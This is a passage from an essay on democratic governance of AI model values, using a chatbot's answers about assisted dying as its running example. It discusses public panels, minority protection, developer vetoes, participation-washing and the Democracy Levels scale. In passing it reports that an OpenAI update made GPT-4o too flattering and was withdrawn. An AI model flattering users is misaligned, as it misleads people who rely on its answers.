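Steingrüber and Baum argue that the third premise confuses the method of putting values into a model, such as RLHF or written principles, with the question of whose values those should be. A developer could use the same algorithm to train on the choices of bishops, philosophers or people picked by lot, so hiring more labellers doesn't by itself give the public any control.

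Perhaps people should have their say through elections instead. Law already constrains developers, and a parliament has a much better claim than a labelling project to decide whether doctors may help patients die. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, argue that participation organised by private companies cannot substitute for democratic politics. Ovadya and colleagues agree that government action is crucial, but they point out that legislation is slow and limited by national borders, and that some governments are themselves undemocratic. A law could also permit both answer A and answer B, and someone would still have to choose between them.

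### Minorities and experts

A majority vote can wrong a minority. Suppose 80 per cent of a panel supports answer A, but most of its disabled members object because they fear such answers will put pressure on people like them. A simple vote would override them. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when people vote on many issues and the losers on one can win on another. This defence is weaker when a group keeps losing on the questions it cares about most.

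A developer could protect certain rights from any vote, or require support from each main group, as Collective Constitutional AI did. But Steingrüber and Baum worry that people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to guide a model. They also point out that somebody must choose the voting rule before any vote has made it legitimate. A panel of experts has a similar problem, since somebody must choose its members.

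Large groups can be very reliable on factual questions. Under Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each voter judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. A large crowd that shares the flu patient's mistake about paracetamol would be almost certain to choose the wrong reply, so experts should judge that question instead.

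The theorem can't settle whether the daughter should support her father unless that question has a correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining the two groups, for example by asking the public which considerations matter and letting experts add any that are missing. The public might mention the father's wishes, his faith and the strain on his family. A palliative-care doctor might add that better pain relief could change what he wants.

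### The case for developer control

If a chatbot gives the daughter dangerous advice, she can't sue a thousand people the company picked by lot. A company that may have to answer for a rule in court has a good reason to want a veto over it. Coyne recognises that extension keeps responsibility with the developer, while evidence and authority spread it more widely. He also thinks companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk to customers.

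Separate panels could also adopt conflicting rules. One might tell the chatbot to stay neutral on moral controversies, and another to give a frank opinion when a user asks for one. A single set of principles helps prevent this. Anthropic calls its constitution "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it. According to Lawfare, the values in the constitution override any other rules that Anthropic or a user adopts. But a single document can provide this kind of consistency whether the company or the public has the power to amend it.

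Speed matters most in an emergency. When OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, waiting for a citizens' panel before withdrawing it would have been absurd. But a policy on assisted dying may last for years, so a company can take several months to decide on it.

Companies also want to keep unreleased models secret. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists intellectual property among the reasons consultations tend to be short. But contracted labellers already sign confidentiality agreements, and panel members could do the same. They could also debate a policy using answers from a model that is already public.

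Campaigners could flood an open vote on assisted dying, just as a model's supporters could flood the voting on Arena. Choosing participants by lot makes this harder because a campaign can't pick who takes part, though it could still lobby those who do. Ovadya and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the qualities a process needs before it gets more power.

These are good reasons to let a company stop a harmful or unworkable rule, but weaker reasons to let it reject a rule without explanation.

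### Participation without power

Suppose a company has already chosen answer B over answer A. It asks 1,000 people for their views, ignores the majority that prefers A, and advertises that it has consulted the public. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing". It may leave the public worse off than no consultation would, because critics now have to argue against a policy that seems to have public approval.

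Birhane and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, trace the problem of participation without power back to the 1920s, when British colonial administrators ruled through local chiefs to give an appearance of participation while keeping control. They also quote Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful claim to have considered all sides while only some of those sides benefit.

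Sloane and colleagues separate participation into work, consultation and justice. People who label data or correct a chatbot's mistakes are working, often without knowing it, so companies should ask for their consent and offer to pay them. Consultation is short and should suit the people and setting involved. Participation as justice requires a long partnership in which people help shape the project, and Sloane and colleagues doubt that a profit-seeking company can manage it.

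Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language. They kept control of this data by refusing to share it with companies, and insisted that any technology built with the data directly benefit Māori people. Contracted labellers can't do this because the developer owns their labels.

Defenders of consultation can reply that it can be useful without transferring power. OpenAI's researcher learned from participants that a model should recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which matters whoever makes the final decision. Ovadya and colleagues add that early exercises, though imperfect, teach organisations how to run better ones, and that attempting too much at once can backfire. This defence is reasonable for a first consultation, but it becomes less convincing if later ones give participants no more power.

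Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people also need ways to challenge decisions collectively. A disability group could then contest the policy on assisted dying after it took effect, even if none of its members had served on the panel.

### How much power has a company given up?

Ovadya and colleagues have devised a six-level scale for measuring this, called the Democracy Levels. It is modelled on the scale for self-driving cars, which is based on how much of the driving the car does. The table applies the Democracy Levels to the policy on assisted dying.

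| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company writes the policy alone. |
| L1 | A public panel makes recommendations, and the company decides what to do with them. |
| L2 | The panel writes a policy that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance. |
| L3 | The panel's policy is binding, provided that it is lawful and technically possible. |
| L4 | A binding panel also meets automatically in certain circumstances, such as before each major release. |
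| L5 | A democratic system with checks and balances also decides when and how panels meet. |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at about L1 because the public's votes informed Anthropic's work, but the company had made no commitments. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for editing and rejecting the public's principles, and L3 if the company had made a binding commitment to adopt them.

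A high level doesn't guarantee a good process. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at L4, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. So Ovadya and colleagues also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, whether they deliberate, and whether outsiders can check what the company does with the result. Collective Constitutional AI did fairly well on representation but poorly on deliberation, because participants voted separately.

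L2 would suit the policy on assisted dying. The company could veto a rule that broke the law or endangered users, but it would have to say in advance what would justify a veto. Without outside checks, it could still stretch "endangered users" to cover almost anything.

### Which public?

A panel also needs a population to represent. A country is the most obvious choice, since assisted dying is legal in some and a crime in others. People in one country share a law and a public debate, and an organiser can draw a sample from them. But a company that sells one chatbot worldwide would need many panels, and some would sit in countries where people can't speak freely.

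A company could instead represent its users, whom it can contact easily. This would leave out the father. It would also favour countries where more people can afford the product and, if the company counted conversations instead of people, the heaviest users.

Nobody could list everyone a language model affects, so they can't all be included, even though that sounds fairest. A sample of the whole world would be possible in principle, but a panel of 1,000 that matched the world's population would include only about eight people from the UK and about 40 from the United States.

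Different groups of people may need to decide different parts of the policy. People in each country could judge what language is respectful there, while a global panel could decide whether the chatbot should ever try to change someone's mind about assisted dying. Someone would still have to decide which group answers which questions, and at L4 or below that could be the company.

Personalised models would avoid some of these disputes. A Catholic user could ask for answers that draw on Catholic teaching, and a secular user for ones that don't, without either having to outvote the other. Steingrüber and Baum think letting people choose between differently aligned systems could prevent coercion, whether experts or the public set the values in each. Ovadya and colleagues say that users should ideally make most decisions, except where the effects extend beyond the user or where people's immediate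 choices differ from what they would want on reflection.

The daughter's question involves both exceptions. She might prefer a chatbot that always agrees with her, and later wish it had told her about better pain relief. Her brother might oppose an assisted death and have a chatbot that agrees with him. Each would then come to their father's bedside more certain than before. Personalisation also can't change the law. And somebody must still decide which settings to offer, and choose the default answer for the many users who will never change them.
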